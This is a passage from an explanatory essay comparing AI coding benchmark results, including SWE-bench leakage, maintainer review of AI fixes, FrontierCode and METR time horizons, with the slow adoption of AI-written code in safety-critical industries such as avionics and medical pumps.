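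The benchmark's problems and solutions also leaked into training data, because they are public and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. The benchmark's flaws lowered scores while the leaks raised them, so a score of 80% could be either too high or too low.

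OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. When OpenAI audited that benchmark as well, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Even a perfect score on a 500-problem benchmark would not show that a model is reliable enough for safety-critical use. By the arithmetic used earlier for failure-free hours, it would show with 95% confidence only that the model fails on fewer than about 0.6% of such problems. With 100 problems, that upper bound would be about 3%.

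### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Passing tests is also a lower standard than the one that software projects apply. METR (2026) asked maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into an open-source project, to judge AI-written fixes from SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. On a simple reading, a score of 60% would mean that the model produces an acceptable fix for about 30% of the problems.

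METR warns against treating this as a limit on what the models can do. The agents, dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, got one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the reviewer's comments and try again. Feedback can greatly improve results. In FORGE, no first draft passed verification, but every controller passed after two or three rounds of feedback.

A maintainer may reject a change because it is clumsy or ignores the project's conventions, flaws that would not affect a patient whose pump runs the code. The rejection rate is therefore a better guide to how much work reviewers will have than to how dangerous the code is.

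Cognition, which sells a coding agent, has built a benchmark that judges code by a maintainer's standards. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that models have shown they can write correct code, but that it is still an open question whether they can write good code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent works alone on a hard issue from a real project. Its change is graded with tests it hasn't seen and a rubric, written by a maintainer, that covers correct behaviour, damage to other functions, clean builds and style, and the project's conventions.

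Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. The similarity to the "half" that METR found doesn't mean that nothing had improved, because METR's figure covers changes that had already passed the tests on fairly ordinary problems, while FrontierCode counts every attempt at problems chosen for difficulty. Two of the companies involved sell coding tools, and a rubric only approximates a maintainer's judgment. Still, a pump maker should find 49.1% more informative than 80.9% on the older benchmark, since the company's reviewers also reject code for reasons that tests don't cover.

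### METR's time horizon

Percentage scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable, and each benchmark eventually stops being useful. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon as a measure that would stay useful longer. METR has kept it up to date since.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR gives a model a few hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the model attempts each one several times. METR also pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks, and uses their average time as the length of the task. It then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to that length:

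success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Once METR has estimated h and β, it can read off the horizon at any success rate q:

horizon at q = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the AI succeeds about half the time. Agents usually finish these tasks much faster than people do. The 50% is an average, and success varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An engineer who could tell in advance which third a task belonged to would find GPT-5 far more useful than if every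 task had a 50% chance of success.

METR's time horizons have risen quickly. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts, lists the 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, a little under a fifth of its 50% horizon. By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%. By then METR's task suite was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do, and METR now calls any measurement above 16 hours on it unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Judging by extrapolations from their scores on other benchmarks,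 recent models probably have 80% horizons of six to nine hours.

Any one model's time horizon is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. The growth rate of these horizons is much better established. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

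### Extending the curve to 99%

A maker of brakes or pumps needs a success rate higher than 50 or 80%, and the formula can also give the horizon at higher rates. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon one fifth as long. At 80%, (1/q − 1) is 1/4, so (1/4)^(1/β) equals 1/5, which makes 1/β about 1.16. At 99%, (1/q − 1) is 1/99, and (1/99)^1.16 is about 0.0048. Multiplying this by 600 minutes gives a 99% horizon of about 2.9 minutes.

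| Success rate | Length of task, in skilled human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes |
| 95% | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 2.9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds |

One model can therefore fit both the claim that AI can do "a day's work" and the claim that it can be trusted only with tiny edits. The bottom rows are too uncertain to quote as measurements, though, because they come from the part of the curve that METR has tested least. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, explaining that an accurate one would need many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Showing 99% success at a single task length with 95% confidence takes about 300 attempts at separate tasks without a failure. METR's earlier suite had roughly 230 tasks in total, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours.

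METR (2026) shows how much the extrapolation depends on a handful of easy tasks. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, which flattens the fitted curve. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about a tenth of its 50% horizon, and the formula then puts its 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. METR refitted the curve as though Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better. On the refitted curve, the 99% horizon would be about four minutes, so a few failures on easy tasks, some of which may reflect the tasks more than the model, change it about twelvefold.

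Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time a task takes humans. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. The illustrative 99% horizon of 2.9 minutes falls in this range, so a tiny change in the success rate could move it almost anywhere between two and 30 minutes.

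Models may have no 99.9% time horizon, meaning no task length at which they succeed 99.9% of the time. One of METR's alternative curves assumes that a model fails at least one task in 200, however short the task. METR based that figure loosely on research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts. If that research is right, skilled engineers have no 99.9% horizon either. Flight software reaches far lower failure rates because other people review, test and trace what each engineer writes, and a supplier would put a model's code through the same steps.

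A failed benchmark task also isn't necessarily dangerous, since much of the failing 1% would be code that doesn't compile or fails an obvious test.

### Benchmarks closer to safety-critical code

METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A horizon measured on general software may therefore greatly overstate or understate the horizon for brake controllers.

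SWE-bench Verified contains only Python. The benchmarks closest to safety-critical code each test one part of the job. RealEmbedBench covers embedded programming, VERINA covers code with formal specifications and proofs, and the small MISRA studies count coding rule violations. No public benchmark appears to grade everything an avionics supplier needs, including code traced to its requirements, tests that reach MC/DC, and a list of every decision the requirements left open.

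Such a benchmark would be feasible. Its developers could take requirements from a retired product, make some deliberately ambiguous, and have independent engineers count the serious defects in each model's output. It would cost far more per task than running a test script. It would also have to stay private, since published solutions could end up in the next model's training data.

### From the benchmark to the workplace

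AI companies have begun to publish how their agents do on real assignments, and the results are well below the benchmarks. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore probably two or three hours, whereas METR's tasks would suggest about a week. The agents' success rate was 54 points higher for monitoring training runs than for writing the code that serves models. That gap is more than twice the improvement in the two-to-four-hour success rate over the seven months since March, so at least inside OpenAI, the kind of task matters more than recent progress in the models.

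Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares models' time horizons inside companies with those extrapolated from benchmark scores, both at an 80% success rate. Faisal puts the horizons inside the companies at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam's extrapolations for the same models are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Part of that gap probably exists because some workplace tasks are impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of a company's assignments can't succeed as written, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its measured horizon falls sharply even if it is very good. Benchmark developers try to remove such tasks, which makes the evaluation fairer. But a car supplier's engineers will also give an agent contradictory requirements, and how it handles them matters a lot.

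Some of METR's new tasks call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the results useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Faisal adds, though, that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where every model was clearly below it a year earlier. METR has only a few such tasks, so it can't yet say how fast models are improving on them. But judgement tasks are the important ones in safety-critical work, because deciding what a pump must never do is much closer to designing an evaluation than to fixing a bug somebody has already described.

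Controlled trials of people working with AI fall between benchmarks and workplace use. METR's follow-up to its 2025 trial of developer speed was hampered because many developers refused to work without AI. To avoid this problem, METR gave every participant AI in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigning them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

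This was a pilot with a single task, and it measures the gain from one model to the next, not the gain over working without AI. The task was also close to ideal for AI because timing the script shows whether it got faster, whereas a pump maker has no such direct way to measure the safety of a dose check.

### Benchmarks and adoption side by side

| | Coding benchmarks | Adoption by safety-critical firms |
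|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | The share of set tasks a model completes, or the length of task it can complete | Whether a firm thinks the tool is worth its full cost, including checks |
| Success rate of interest | 50 or 80% | Well above 99%, after checks |
| Cost of a failure | A lower score | Recalls, lawsuits, large losses or deaths |
| Who checks | A test script, sometimes with a rubric | Reviewers and testers, and in aviation the authority |
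| Delay | Weeks after a model's release | Years |
| Main bias | Too high, because of tidy tasks and leaked answers | Too low, because of rules, old impressions and secrecy |

The biases listed are only the usual ones. Broken tests lower a benchmark score, and managers' targets can raise adoption at a bank.

Suppose an avionics supplier tried a coding agent in late 2024, rejected it, and hasn't reconsidered since. A 2026 survey would still count it as a firm that refuses AI. If time horizons had doubled every 3.6 months, those of today's models would be about 100 times as long as the rejected agent's. At the slower pace that Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025, a little less than two doublings a year, they would be about ten times as long. In either case, the supplier's refusal is evidence about an obsolete tool.

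### Why the two disagree

Benchmark scores have risen very fast, while the use of AI in high-integrity code remains almost invisible. Four possible explanations could all be partly true, but each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | What one should see if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks overstate what the tools can do | Firms that face no approval rules find the same shortfall, and the gap narrows as tests become more realistic |
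| Adoption lags behind capability | Use keeps spreading even among firms whose tools have stopped improving |
| Benchmarks and adoption measure different things | Use depends on how cheaply a firm can catch or undo mistakes, and the gap survives a perfect benchmark |
| Firms use AI without saying so | Anonymous surveys, inspections and court cases reveal far more use than announcements |

OpenAI and Google are a good test of whether benchmarks overstate how well coding agents perform in practice. No authority approves their research code, their staff are expert users, and they want their own tools to succeed. Their agents still fall far short of the time horizons measured on benchmarks, so certification can't be the only reason for a gap. The tools are nonetheless useful to these companies, which let AI write most of their code. A tool that succeeds at half of the longer tasks is worth having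 where failures do little harm.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan defend the lag explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will do more to set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, so their position combines two of the explanations. Most of the barriers that Sun and Staron's experts described would remain even with a much better model, which is consistent with the organisational part of the argument.

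It is hard to tell whether adoption trails benchmark scores because of lag or because the two measure different things, since both explanations predict that banks will adopt AI coding before aircraft makers, as they have. Adoption within a single bank might distinguish them. If the cause is lag, AI-written code should reach the ledger a few years after the mobile app, because people have become used to it. If adoption instead depends on the cost of mistakes, the code should reach the ledger only when checking gets cheaper or a bad change gets easier to reverse. The hypothetical avionics firm described earlier, which only breaks even on an error-free tool, would never adopt one just because time had passed.

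Most respondents to RunSafe Security's survey had put AI-generated code into production. This is consistent with firms using such code without announcing it, but the survey did not report integrity levels.

People who expect adoption to catch up quickly rely more on the trend than on today's level. Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with 40 hours near the top of her range. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and by March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. Models reached a horizon of about a working week in November. METR also expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If the illustrative 99% horizon of 2.9 minutes doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach two hours in about 19 months. At that rate, a workplace horizon 33 or 41 times shorter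 than the benchmark's is only 18 or 19 months behind it. Claude's proofs for 123 libraries suggest that AI could also reduce the cost of checking, and that cost keeps the hypothetical avionics firm from adopting AI.

This case assumes that time horizons for workplace tasks, and horizons at 99% success, grow as fast as the ones METR measures. Nobody has measured the growth at 99%. Naam's data are evidence against the workplace assumption, since OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark extrapolations did. But the data cover only four months at one company, and OpenAI's researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved. If workplace horizons keep growing slowly through 2027 while benchmark horizons keep doubling, the benchmark trend will be a poor guide to when a pump maker could rely on these tools.
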